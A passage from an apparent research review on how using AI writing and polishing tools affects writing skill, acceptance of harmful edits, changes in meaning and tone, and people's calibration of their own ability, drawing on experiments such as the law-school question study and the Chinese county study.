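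Other problems make the comparison less certain. The researchers compared existing classes instead of assigning students at random. The free version of ChatGPT could not handle a whole class on one network, so the students had to edit at home, where Thomas and Huntley could not check that the self-editing group avoided AI or that students in either group revised carefully. They also found more plagiarised work in the ChatGPT group, including some first drafts, which they removed. Those drafts may have come from the students who relied on AI most.

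Both groups wrote their first drafts alone, so ChatGPT took over only part of the revising. The experiment is therefore close to polishing, but it can't show what happens to people who stop drafting. It also had no group that skipped editing, so it's unclear whether either kind of editing taught the students anything beyond what the rest of the course did.

Riva and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which Fan and colleagues gave some of 117 university students ChatGPT to help with an essay. These students' essays improved, but they did not gain significantly more knowledge than the other students or apply it better to a new task. The tests took place at the end of the session, so they did not measure effects on later writing.

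### When the help stops

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested what people could do immediately after losing access to AI. They ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited through Prolific. Two experiments used fractions and the third used reading comprehension, which is the closest to writing, but none asked people to write.

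In the reading experiment, 201 people answered one easy question alone and then five questions from practice materials for the SAT, an American university admission test. About half of them had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar for those five. Everyone then answered three more questions alone. The results cover the 168 people who passed the initial checks. Those who had used AI solved 76% of the last three questions, compared with 89% for those who had worked alone throughout.

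People who had used AI also gave up more often, skipping 8% of the questions compared with 1% in the other group. The researchers counted any answer given in less than five seconds as a skip, because that was too little time to read the text. Assuming that skipped questions counted as unsolved, the skips explain about half of the gap in solved questions, since the AI group solved about 83% of the questions they attempted and the other group about 90%. But the skip rates are based on small numbers, roughly 20 skipped questions in the AI group and two or three in the other.

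The fraction experiments give weaker support for the idea that AI makes people give up. In the first, the AI group solved 57% of the final problems and skipped 20%, while the group without AI solved 74% and skipped 11%. But the researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the practice problems, and people with AI could pass that check by copying its answers. The check, together with a simple attention test, removed 43 people from the group without AI but only six from the AI group, so more weak students remained there.

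Liu and colleagues fixed this in the second experiment by testing everyone before the AI was available. The gap in solved problems shrank to six points (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping (10% against 7%) could easily have been due to chance. So the best evidence that people gave up more comes from the reading experiment, which also screened people with a question at the start.

How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second fraction experiment, 61% of those with AI said they had mainly asked it for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while people who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people without AI. Those who had AI but said they had not used it solved the most, at 89%.

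People who ignored the AI had a solve rate 12 percentage points higher at the end than people who never had it, although the two groups had done much the same work and had similar scores at the start. The people who ignored it were probably more motivated or more able in a way that the first test missed. If so, the people who asked for answers may also have been less motivated from the start, and the AI may explain only part of their poor results.

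Liu and colleagues suggest that people who get answers in seconds start to expect tasks to take seconds, so working alone feels slower than it used to. An office manager could feel the same about a letter that takes her 20 minutes to write. But participants in the fraction experiments had little reason to keep trying, because their pay did not depend on their answers and the researchers had told them there was no penalty for mistakes. Someone who wants a refund for a damaged delivery has more reason to finish the letter asking for it.

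The design also can't show whether the AI users did worse because they lost the tool or because they had practised less, since the people without AI had just answered five reading questions by themselves. The researchers didn't test anyone again later, so it is unknown whether the AI users caught up within hours or stayed behind for days.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found a similar pattern in school mathematics. Riva and colleagues report that the field experiment involved nearly 1,000 secondary-school students, some of whom could use GPT-4 while practising. Compared with students who had no AI, those with unrestricted access got 48% higher grades in practice but 17% lower grades on a later exam without AI. A version that gave hints instead of solutions largely prevented the drop in exam grades. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) note in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* that the students,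 who were in Turkey, took the exam in the same 90-minute session as the practice, so this result also combines the effect of missed practice with the shock of losing the tool.

A study of people at work found the opposite. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant for customer chats. With the assistant, agents solved 15% more problems per hour. Riva and colleagues report that the agents kept part of this gain when system outages left them without the assistant. The assistant had learned from the replies of the company's best agents, so months of using it gave the others good examples to learn from. But solving customers' problems depends on knowing the answers as well as on writing, and the agents may have learned the answers rather than how to write.

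### Homework and exams in a Chinese county

Strömberg and colleagues studied the effects of AI over a much longer period, using 30 months of records for 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in a county in central China. In a June 2025 survey, the students reported when they had started using AI, and about 80% had done so by then. Most used general chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek.

Six months after starting to use AI, students scored 18% higher on homework than they would have otherwise and 20% lower on exams. These percentages are relative to the average score of students who had not yet started using AI. Students also finished each assignment in about 45 minutes instead of 64. The homework scores measure assisted performance, because students did the weekly assignments outside class and could use AI. The exams were monthly closed-book tests in each subject, so they measure unaided performance.

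Nobody assigned the students to use AI. Strömberg and colleagues compared the change in each new user's scores with the change among students who never used it, as in the formula for the effect on skill. Before the new users started, their scores were nearly the same as those of the students who never used AI, and the two groups' scores moved in parallel.

Exam scores fell less in languages than in other subjects. They dropped by 17% in English and 9% in Chinese, compared with an average of 22% in mathematics and the sciences and 27% in the social sciences. The amount of AI use does not explain this, since between 30% and 40% of students used AI for Chinese, about the same as for the social sciences. Perhaps students get enough practice in Chinese outside their homework, whereas they learn much of their politics and geography from homework. The language scores cover the whole subject, so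 they don't show how much the students' writing suffered.

Judging by the entrance exams, students seem mostly to have learned less while using AI, rather than forgotten what they already knew. For students who had used AI for two years or more, scores fell by 18% on the university entrance exam and 24% on the one for upper secondary school. Students who had started recently lost much less. Strömberg and colleagues explain that these exams cover several years of material, and that using AI does not affect what students learned before they started. If AI had caused students to forget earlier material, recent users would probably have lost more.

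Most of the students seem to have had AI answer their homework questions rather than polish their own work. After more than five months of AI use, 81% of them finished their homework faster than the fastest students without AI. Users who spent as long on homework as students without AI got higher homework marks and similar exam scores. That pattern is closer to polishing and is encouraging, but the students chose how much time to spend, and those who kept working may have had stricter parents or known better how to learn with AI.

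The size of the losses has raised doubts. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes calls the fall in monthly exam scores, 1.4 standard deviations, extraordinarily large for education research. The figure is large partly because averaging over many subjects reduces the spread between students, which makes the same fall look bigger in standard deviations. In mathematics alone, the fall was 0.84 standard deviations. Demombynes also suggests that some students may have started using AI after a shock that would have hurt their grades anyway, such as a parent leaving to work in another part of China. Strömberg and colleagues reply that shocks this harmful are very rare, as only five students who were not using AI saw their exam scores fall by more than 20% over six months.

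It is also puzzling that students' exam scores fell by a fifth when the time they saved on homework was only 5–6% of their weekly study time. Strömberg and colleagues think the students probably also used AI for other schoolwork, and that people who skip the homework also learn less in class. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

### Coursework and brain recordings

Researchers have also looked for signs of skill loss in students' coursework, which is plentiful but shows only what students can do with whatever help they had. For *Style, Sentiment, and Quality of Undergraduate Writing in the AI Era*, Matthew Mak, a psychologist at the University of Warwick, and colleagues analysed 4,820 reports that 2,000 psychology undergraduates wrote between 2016 and 2025. Words typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve", became much more common after its release in 2022 and then declined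 in 2025, possibly because students had learned to hide such signs of AI use. The reports also became more positive in tone, whatever their topic. Grades stayed about the same.

Stable grades could mean that the students wrote as well as before, or that they had become worse at writing alone and AI made up the difference. Markers might also have raised their standards when every report became fluent, or given most of the marks for the research rather than the prose. Mak and colleagues compared whole cohorts and did not record which students used AI, so they could not test any of these explanations.

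According to Times Higher Education's *Grade inflation much higher in ‘AI-exposed’ degrees* (2026), Igor Chirikov analysed the marks of more than 500,000 students at a university in Texas. In courses where AI could help with the assessed writing, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points from 2022, or about 30%. The rise was most common where students did written work at home. Because these grades measure assisted performance, the rise does not show that students learned to write.

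Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 54 people to write essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools, while electrodes on their scalps recorded their brain activity. According to a summary by Strömberg and colleagues, people who wrote with ChatGPT were worse at recalling their own arguments and had lower connectivity between areas of their brains while they wrote.

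Connectivity measures how closely activity in different parts of the brain is linked. People who have a program write for them do less of the work, so lower connectivity during the task is not surprising, and it does not show that they would write worse the next day. Remembering an essay is also different from being able to write one, although someone who can't remember her argument probably learned little from making it.

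Only 18 people came back for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had written without tools used it. This was the closest the experiment came to testing people after they lost access to the tool, but with such small groups, one or two unusual people could change the result. The experiment also provides little evidence about polishing, because people who draft a text themselves know what they argued before ChatGPT changes the wording.

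### Losing a skill one already had

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken an established skill comes from medicine. Endoscopists in Poland, who had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies, began using an AI system that flags adenomas, a type of precancerous growth, during the examination. According to Lenharo, they had the system only on some days, so researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after it was introduced.

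In the three months before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI, a drop of 6 percentage points, or about a fifth. If the examinations are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the drop is about 1.5 to 10.5 percentage points. Results from the same doctor tend to be similar, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

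A study of skill loss needs people who were already skilled and a measure of their unaided work from before the AI arrived, and this one had both. But it had no comparison group of doctors who never got the system, and something else might have changed between the two periods, such as the patients or the doctors' workload.

Even if the AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any ability. The researchers suggest that regular use of AI makes doctors less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to decide without it. A doctor who is used to waiting for the system to mark a growth might look less carefully but still be able to recognise one. That would be a withdrawal effect, and it might disappear after a few weeks without the system. To find out, the researchers would need to take the system away for longer and see whether detection recovered.

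Looking for adenomas is like proofreading, since both involve searching for small things that are easy to miss. An office manager who expects a chatbot to catch her mistakes may likewise read her own emails less carefully. But polishing tools also choose words and rearrange sentences, and the colonoscopy study doesn't show whether people lose those skills.

Older research on automation shows that skills can fade if people stop using them for long enough. Lenharo also describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than ten years. When they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Trattner cites research on airline pilots, whose rarely practised skills decline in automated cockpits, especially mental ones such as navigating and remembering procedures. For writers, this suggests that the skills most at risk are those the tool takes over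 completely. Someone who drafts every email herself and has a chatbot correct it still practises deciding what to say, but she may stop practising how to shorten a sentence or spot a missing verb.

The experiment with 133 patent lawyers comes closest to following skilled writers. After three months, the lawyers marked up a patent draft with corrections, without using AI. Riva and colleagues report that those who had used the AI assistant did better than those who had not, but that the advantage was concentrated among senior lawyers. Juniors, whose assisted drafts had improved most, showed no average gain. *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, the registered plan for what appears to be the same trial, calls for independent raters to score the work without knowing who had used AI.

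The senior lawyers therefore showed no sign of atrophy after three months, and may have learned something from the tool. The juniors seem to have learned about as much as they would have without it, despite producing better drafts. However, correcting a draft mainly tests whether a lawyer can see what is wrong with it, so a lawyer who had become slower or clumsier at writing a patent from scratch could still have done well. Three months is also short compared with the ten years the accountants used their system.

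## Accepting edits without checking them

After three months with an AI assistant, the senior patent lawyers could still see what was wrong with a draft. People who polish their writing with AI need the same skill, because some of the tool's edits make the text worse. A writer trusts a tool the right amount when she expects it to be right about as often as it is. To judge whether she also relies on it sensibly, researchers have to count both the bad edits she accepts and the good ones she rejects.

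### Two ways to be wrong about an edit

A writer can accept an edit that harms her text or reject one that would have improved it. Each mistake has its own rate:

overreliance rate = harmful edits accepted / all harmful edits

underreliance rate = helpful edits rejected / all helpful edits

Suppose the office manager has a chatbot polish a long report, and it makes 40 edits. Of these, 36 help and 4 change the meaning, for example by turning "up to 30 boxes" into "30 boxes". She could deal with them in several ways:

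| What she does | Right decisions | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 36 of 40 (90%) | 100% | 0% |
| Checks each edit, catching 3 harmful ones but rejecting 6 helpful ones | 33 of 40 (83%) | 25% | 17% |
| Rejects everything | 4 of 40 (10%) | 0% | 100% |

Accepting every edit gives the most correct decisions, but it also lets through every change of meaning. Accepting all 40 edits is better than leaving the draft alone as long as one harmful edit does less harm than nine helpful edits do good. That is probably true of a note to a colleague, but in a refund claim, one wrong amount could matter more than 36 smoother sentences.

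The 90% is also an average across different kinds of edits. If 25 of the 40 edits correct spelling and punctuation, and all 25 help, the tool is right about only 11 of the other 15, or 73%. The office manager could reasonably accept the spelling corrections unread and still read every sentence the tool rephrased.

Calculating these rates for real writers requires knowing which edits are harmful. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* notes that earlier research on overreliance mostly used multiple-choice decisions, in which an answer is either right or wrong. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) knew which suggestions were flawed because they planted the flaws themselves. Students in a data science course at an American university wrote a short research proposal, and GPT-4.1 returned eight suggestions for improving it. Four were sound. The others recommended an invented theory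 with fake references, an irrelevant data source, a wrong interpretation of the results, and a structure unsuited to a proposal.

The 65 students who only accepted or rejected suggestions accepted 65% of the flawed ones (their overreliance rate) and 81% of the sound ones (an underreliance rate of 19%). They could tell good suggestions from bad ones, but not very well. Twenty of them accepted all eight suggestions, typically in under a minute, or about seven seconds each.

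Another 64 students had to write a reason for every decision. They accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions and 86% of the sound ones, so they became more selective without becoming more suspicious overall. Many of their reasons were thin, such as "worth adding", so the requirement may have worked partly by slowing them down.

Half of these suggestions were flawed, probably a far higher share than an ordinary tool produces, and most were about the proposal's content rather than its wording. The students also saw each change described in a list. A polishing tool often returns only the finished text, so the writer has to find the changes before she can judge them.

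### What models change when asked for a light edit

Researchers in grammar correction use the term "over-correction" when a model told to fix only errors also rewrites correct text to make it more fluent (Goto, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026, *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*). *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) cites evidence that changing the prompt is enough to move GPT models from minimal corrections to freer rewriting. Many of these extra edits are harmless, but any of them could change what the writer meant.

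*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared how models and human writers revised the same essays. University students wrote the 86 essays, about self-driving cars, in 2021, before ChatGPT, and revised them after an expert commented on each one. The researchers gave the first drafts and the comments to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with various instructions, including one to make only minimal edits and one to correct only the grammar.

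To measure how far each revision moved from the draft, the researchers compared the embeddings of the two texts, as Park and colleagues did to detect paraphrasing. The students' revisions moved a short way in many directions, while the models' moved further and mostly in the same direction. Even when instructed to make minimal edits, the models used 40–87% more adjectives and 31–56% fewer pronouns.

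In one draft, a student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars do not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps America is not ready" for them. Claude Haiku's grammar edit changed this to say that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, and yet America is not ready. The edit reversed the student's reason, dropped the "perhaps" and made the argument incoherent.

However, the models were given the expert's comments, which covered content as well as wording, so some of the changes may have been attempts to follow them. The comments can't explain everything, because the emotional tone of the revisions moved even further from the drafts when the researchers left the comments out. Embeddings also change with wording, so some of the shift in embeddings may reflect new vocabulary rather than a new claim.

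A rewrite can easily drop a word like "perhaps". In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models paraphrase 397 one-sentence scientific findings. Depending on the model, between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrases changed how certain the finding sounded. In their rewriting tasks, most models were 1.5 to 2 times more likely to raise the certainty than to lower it.

Paraphrasing usually changes more words than polishing does, so these figures are probably too high for light edits. Another model judged the certainty, and human judges agreed only weakly with each other about it. But the effect can build up over repeated edits. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, it had made 20% of them more certain after one round and 40% after five. A writer who polishes a text several times with AI may run the same risk.

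Other evidence suggests that light edits seldom change the meaning. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), people compared scientific claims before and after a model rewrote them, sometimes only to fix the grammar. They agreed that the meaning rarely changed but disagreed about which claims had changed. The prompts also told the model to keep the meaning, which many users don't think to ask for.

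Polishing can change a message's tone without changing its facts. In *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, Chen and Chen (2026) took thousands of messages that people had already rated for qualities such as hostility, politeness and distress, and tested the request "Please polish this message before I send it. Keep its meaning." They trained a program to estimate these qualities and checked how well its estimates for the polished messages matched the original ratings.

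The loss depended on how much the model rewrote. Qwen3-14B changed 10% of the words and kept nearly all of the signal. Llama-3.1-8B changed 36% and kept 67% of the signal for politeness and 42% of the signal for hostility. Across all the conditions, the signal fell by about 8 points for politeness and 10 for hostility with every additional 10% of words changed, but by less than one point for topic or irony. When asked to correct only the grammar, the models changed about 3–6% of the words and left the signals almost intact.

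Many writers want a tool to remove their rudeness. But an office manager writing her third complaint about wet boxes may want the supplier to see that she is angrier than she was the first time. A tool that makes all three letters equally polite hides her growing anger. Chen and Chen tested only small models that anyone can download, and the leading chatbots may keep more of the tone.

AI editing also affects voice. According to *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026), it mainly raises lexical density, the share of words that carry content, such as nouns and verbs. Text that a model writes from scratch differs from human writing mainly in other ways.

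Asking a tool to correct only the grammar therefore seems safer than asking it to "improve" or "polish" the text, though Claude Haiku's edit of the self-driving essay shows that a grammar-only request can still go wrong. None of these studies counted harmful edits as a share of all edits, so they don't provide a real figure to replace the invented 4 out of 40.

### Whether writers notice

People accepted bad corrections long before chatbots. Dennis Galletta, a professor of information systems, and colleagues had students proofread a business letter in Word 2003 with the spelling and grammar checker either on or off. Government Technology reported that, among the 33 undergraduates, those with higher SAT verbal scores averaged 5 errors without the checker and 16 with it, while those with lower scores averaged 12.3 without it and 17 with it.

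The checker helped students, especially weaker ones, fix the mistakes it had correctly underlined. But both strong and weak students spoiled correct passages that it had marked as wrong. The stronger students also overlooked about twice as many of the mistakes it had failed to mark. Both rates leave out those missed mistakes because they count only the edits a tool proposes. Each average comes from only about eight undergraduates, but the rise from 5 errors to 16 is large.

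Modern tools make fewer grammatical mistakes, and their edits are harder to fault because they read well. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political issues. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version, sometimes by improving or rewriting the person's own paragraph. The writers had to edit this version until it reflected their opinion, but 77% of the time they changed nothing. In 63% of cases they preferred it to their own paragraph, and about half of those times they said it expressed their opinion better.

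Other people then rated the paragraphs and their writers without knowing that AI was involved. When a model had only improved or rewritten the writer's own paragraph, ratings changed by an average of 5 to 6 points on 100-point scales. Some of these changes were welcome, as the paragraphs also seemed clearer. But across the whole study, AI made writers seem more politically extreme, which most writers said they did not want.

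Röttger and colleagues tested whether writers accept these changes because they don't know AI makes them. They recruited 669 more people and warned some of them, for example, that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The warnings did not reliably change how often people edited the text or preferred it, so the researchers conclude that ignorance is an unlikely explanation. But a general warning doesn't show a writer which sentence has changed, and the participants had little to lose from a paragraph that was slightly too strong.

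Scientists seem similarly accepting of AI writing. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), researchers revised abstracts without knowing who had written them. They thought the AI-written ones were closer to ready for submission, and they intended to change them less.

A writer might ask a second model to check the edits instead. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, planted one change of meaning in each of 80 passages, such as "roughly 1.5 percent" becoming "exactly 1.5 percent", and had four models judge whether the new version kept the meaning. They wrongly approved between 0% and 45% of the changes when the rest of the passage stayed the same, and between 23% and 79% when another model had reworded the rest.

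The altered sentence was identical in both versions, so the new wording around it made the change easier to miss or excuse. One model classed the shift from "often" to "always" as minor and approved the passage. With a short checklist of changes to look for, such as those in frequency or certainty, three of the four models approved at most one altered passage each. Kaliutau did not test human readers, but they face the same difficulty when a tool rewords a whole paragraph.

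### Putting one's own style back

Some writers accept a tool's text and then try to make it sound like themselves. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues tested how well this works with 81 people. Participants chose tasks in which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or a letter of apology. They wrote two texts alone. For four others, they supplied the details, a model wrote a draft of about 150 words, and they edited it for at least two minutes to reflect their own style.

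The machine writes first here, which reverses the order of polishing, but this is still a good test of whether people can see how a model has changed their voice. The researchers measured style with a program that turns texts into numbers, so that texts by the same author get similar numbers. Participants also rated how well each text captured their style.

The participants thought their edits had fully restored their own style, rating the edited drafts as just as typical of it as the texts they had written alone (a difference of 0.01 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.17 to 0.19). The unedited drafts had scored about half a standard deviation lower.

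By the program's measurements, editing only partly restored each person's own style. It moved the drafts 0.55 standard deviations towards that person's own writing, but the edited drafts were still much closer to AI-generated text than to the person's unaided writing. They were also closer to other people's edited drafts than to the writer's own unaided texts, so some of the model's habits remained after everyone's editing. The correlation between people's ratings and the program's measurements was only 0.24, so one explains about 6% of the variation in the other.

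The participants may have missed these traces, or they may not have cared about them. Someone who changes "cozy" to "comfortable" and cuts a flowery phrase has fixed what bothered her, and the program may be measuring habits of punctuation or sentence structure that she doesn't consider part of her style. Baumler and colleagues acknowledge this. They also had only two unaided texts from each person, on different topics from the edited ones, which may have made the edited drafts seem less like the participants' own writing than they were. The experiment shows that people's sense that a text sounds like them is poor evidence that the model's style is gone, but it doesn't show that the participants were wrong about what mattered to them.

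### Time saved, and whether use feeds itself

People may also rely on a tool because they overestimate how much time it saves. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,691 American adults on tasks that take less than five minutes, including finding a spelling error and rewriting a sentence more clearly.

One group predicted how long the tasks would take, and another group did them. The first group predicted 99 seconds for working alone, close to the actual 93.7, but only 43.3 seconds for working with a chatbot, which actually took 86.2. The predicted saving was 55.7 seconds, while the actual saving was 7.5 seconds, which could be due to chance. On the easier versions of the tasks, the chatbot users were 10 seconds slower than people working alone. Across all the tasks, they spent an average of 48.7 seconds writing the prompt, longer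 than the first group had predicted a whole task with the chatbot would take.

Polishing may save more time in an email program, where the writer can click a button instead of writing a prompt. Editing help saved no time in the 2024 experiment with 200-word essays and stories, but it may save some on longer texts.

In the last experiment, some of the 592 participants had to do two tasks with the chatbot, while others did two alone. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use the chatbot. Those who had started with it chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. They were also less likely to agree that working alone was faster, although it usually was on easy tasks.

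Yu and colleagues warn that this could become a feedback loop, in which using AI makes people overestimate it and the overestimate makes them use it more. Their experiment supports the first step but did not test the second, because it did not change people's beliefs about time to see whether their use changed. The researchers also asked about time only after the last task, when people who had chosen the chatbot may have wanted to justify that choice. Yu and colleagues accept that inertia could also explain the result, and they followed people for only one session. They found that use carries over from one task to the next, but this does not establish a feedback loop.

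To test for a loop, researchers could show half of the participants how long each method really takes and see whether they use the chatbot less over the following weeks.

Polishing could plausibly create a different loop. A writer who doesn't check edits never finds the harmful ones, so she thinks the tool is better than it is and sees even less reason to check. In the essay experiment, trust did rise from one exchange to the next. Tao and colleagues describe a similar cycle, in which people who defer to AI get less practice at judging its suggestions. No experiment has followed writers long enough to observe the loop in polishing, and complaints from readers could interrupt it. For example, the office manager might learn to check amounts when the supplier asks why she wants a refund for both deliveries.

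## How far people misjudge their own ability

People who polish their writing with AI may come to overrate their own ability as well as the tool, because the letters they send are better than the ones they could write alone. To test this, researchers have to compare people's beliefs about their ability with their actual ability.

### Bias and resolution

Calibration has two parts. Bias is the average error in someone's estimates:

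bias = average estimate − average score

Bias is positive when the office manager overrates herself and negative when she underrates herself. Resolution is whether she is more confident on the tasks she does better. Suppose she scores 70 on emails and 50 on reports, but rates herself 50 on emails and 70 on reports. Her average estimate and average score are both 60, so her bias is zero, but her resolution is very poor because she is more confident on the task she does worse. She will probably polish the emails, which are already good, and send off the reports as they are.

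Polishing complicates bias because the writer now has two scores. Suppose the office manager scores 60 on letters she writes alone and 80 on letters she polishes with a chatbot, and rates her ability to write alone at 72:

bias against her unaided score = 72 − 60 = +12

bias against her assisted score = 72 − 80 = −8

She was rating her writing without the tool, so +12 is the right figure. A researcher who had only her polished letters would get −8 and conclude that she was too modest.

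The same numbers suggest how much of the tool's work she counts as her own. The tool adds 20 points to her letters, and her rating is 12 points above what she can do alone:

share of the tool's gain she credits to herself = 12 / 20 = 60%

The share could also be negative. If seeing the polished versions had discouraged her and she had rated herself at 54, it would be −30%. But the calculation is valid only if she would have rated herself correctly had she never used the tool, and many people overrate themselves even without AI.

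*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes a study of 249 people in which those who overrated their own competence tended to reject AI advice that they should have accepted. An office manager who overrates her writing may likewise turn down edits that would have helped.

### Why polished text misleads

A polished letter is easy to read, and people tend to mistake ease for ability. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) cites a 2005 study by Koriat and Bjork, who found strong overconfidence when material felt fluent. Someone who spends ten minutes on one sentence also learns that she finds that kind of sentence hard, but someone who types a rough version and lets the chatbot fix it may never find out. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) makes a similar point about AI answers in general, which arrive so quickly and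 read so well that people miss the signs of difficulty that would normally make them check.

AI advice can reduce people's doubt even when it is wrong. *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a study of wrong AI advice in which people's accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, while the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3%.

The writer also remembers helping to write the letter. The office manager chose the facts, asked for the refund and approved the final version, so it's natural for her to think of it as her work.

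Finally, a writer who uses an AI tool never sees the letter she would have written alone. If she has the tool polish her own draft, she has better evidence of her ability than if she asks it for a finished letter, because she has the draft. But if she knows the tool will correct her draft, she probably won't proofread it. The draft is then worse than her best unaided work and the polished version is better, so neither shows her how well she writes.

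People misjudged themselves in a similar way before chatbots. Colombatto and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Fisher and colleagues, and later work, showing that searching the internet inflated people's confidence in their own knowledge. The usual explanation is that people mistake what they have found for something they knew. This mistake may be easier to make with a polished letter than with a web page, because the letter contains the writer's own facts and signature.

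### Law school questions with ChatGPT

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments on how accurately people judge their own performance. In the first, 246 Americans answered 20 multiple-choice logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test, with ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) beside the questions. They had to send it at least one prompt per question. They rated how sure they were of each answer, and at the end they estimated how many they had got right using the AI.

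On average, participants using ChatGPT got 13.0 questions right but estimated 16.5, overestimating their score by 3.5. The researchers compared them with 3,543 people who had answered the same questions without AI for an earlier study and got an average of 9.5 right. Their statistical model estimated that the overestimate was about twice as large with AI as without. But the two groups came from different studies, so something other than ChatGPT could explain the difference.

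In the second experiment, Fernandes and colleagues recruited their own comparison group and promised everyone a bonus for an accurate estimate. These are the results for 452 people:

| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 20 | 13.31 | 9.71 |
| Average estimate | 17.13 | 13.62 |
| Bias | +3.82 | +3.91 |
| Resolution | 0.62 | 0.61 |

In Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, the groups with and without AI both overrated themselves by nearly four questions. The difference in bias was 0.09 of a question, and the reported statistics imply a margin of error of about 0.8 either way. This result does not support the title's implication that people judge themselves better without AI.

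Resolution was also the same. It is the chance that a participant was surer of a randomly chosen right answer than of a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect self-knowledge would give 1. Participants in both groups could tell their right answers from their wrong ones only slightly better than chance.

People with ChatGPT did underestimate their mistakes by a larger factor than people without it. They thought they had got 2.9 questions wrong but had got 6.7 wrong, 2.3 times as many. People without it thought they had got 6.4 wrong but had got 10.3 wrong, 1.6 times as many. For someone deciding whether to proofread a letter, the number of mistakes she thinks are left probably matters more than her overall grade.

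This comparison is better than the one in the first experiment, but people may not have been assigned to the groups at random. The researchers write that they split the sample in two, but they don't say the split was random. They also excluded 43 people from the group without AI and only five from the other, mostly for finishing too quickly.

Fernandes and colleagues also looked for the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of the weakest performers to overrate themselves most. In the original 1999 research, students in the bottom quarter placed themselves at the 62nd percentile on average. In Fernandes and colleagues' model, the effect appeared among people without AI but not among those with it. In their first experiment, the 110 lowest scorers overrated themselves by an average of 4.5 questions and the 22 highest by 1.7, although Dolan (2025), in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately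 assess their own competence*, describes low and high performers with AI as overrating themselves by similar amounts. Some of the gap between the two groups comes from sorting people by score, since bad luck on the test lowers a score but not necessarily the estimate.

### What people thought they could do alone

For polishing, the most useful question in the first experiment was how many test questions participants thought they would get right without AI. The researchers say little about the answers, which averaged 11.64 before participants took the 20-question test with ChatGPT and 11.61 after. People who had taken the test without AI scored about 9.5 on average, so the participants probably overrated their unaided ability by about two questions, both before and after using ChatGPT.

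Their average estimate of how many questions ChatGPT would get right on its own did change, from 16.5 before the test to 17.7 afterwards. ChatGPT averaged 13.65. The estimates varied so much that some people must have entered numbers above 20, which makes the average estimates unreliable. Still, two of the four score groups showed no sign of such entries, and their estimates after the test averaged about 18.

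Participants therefore expected a high score with ChatGPT largely because they trusted it too much, rather than because they overrated their own ability. This fits how they said they had used the chatbot, as 59% gave answers that showed heavy reliance, such as pasting in the question and accepting the reply.

Another 22% worked out their own answers and used ChatGPT to check them, which is closer to polishing. They scored 10.5 on average but estimated 16.0, the largest bias of any group. If correct, this result is worrying for people who polish. However, the group averages imply an overall score of 12.5, not the 13.0 that Fernandes and colleagues report, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. Participants also chose how to use ChatGPT, and those who preferred their own answers may already have been overconfident.

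### Confidence that did not carry over

In the event-planning experiments, ChatGPT's plans gave a boost to people who started with low confidence, but it did not carry over to planning alone. People randomly given AI plans for the two middle events were no more confident in themselves before the last event, which everyone planned alone, than people given none. An office manager might similarly feel good about the letter she has just polished but no better about the next one.

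Two plans may have been too few to change people's opinions of themselves, and the events had little in common. Planning a camping trip with ChatGPT doesn't teach someone much about whether she could organise an office recruitment event. Koch describes another randomised experiment in which the effect did last. People's confidence in their own judgments rose and fell with the confidence an AI system expressed, and those who had worked with an AI that expressed high confidence stayed more confident after they stopped using it. Polishing tools rarely show a confidence level for their edits, so writers may be less exposed to this effect.

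The event-planning experiments can't show bias, because participants rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and that scale can't be compared directly with the quality of a plan. They can show something about resolution, because the researchers checked whether more confident people had written more complete plans, using GPT-4 to count how many steps of a model plan each participant had included.

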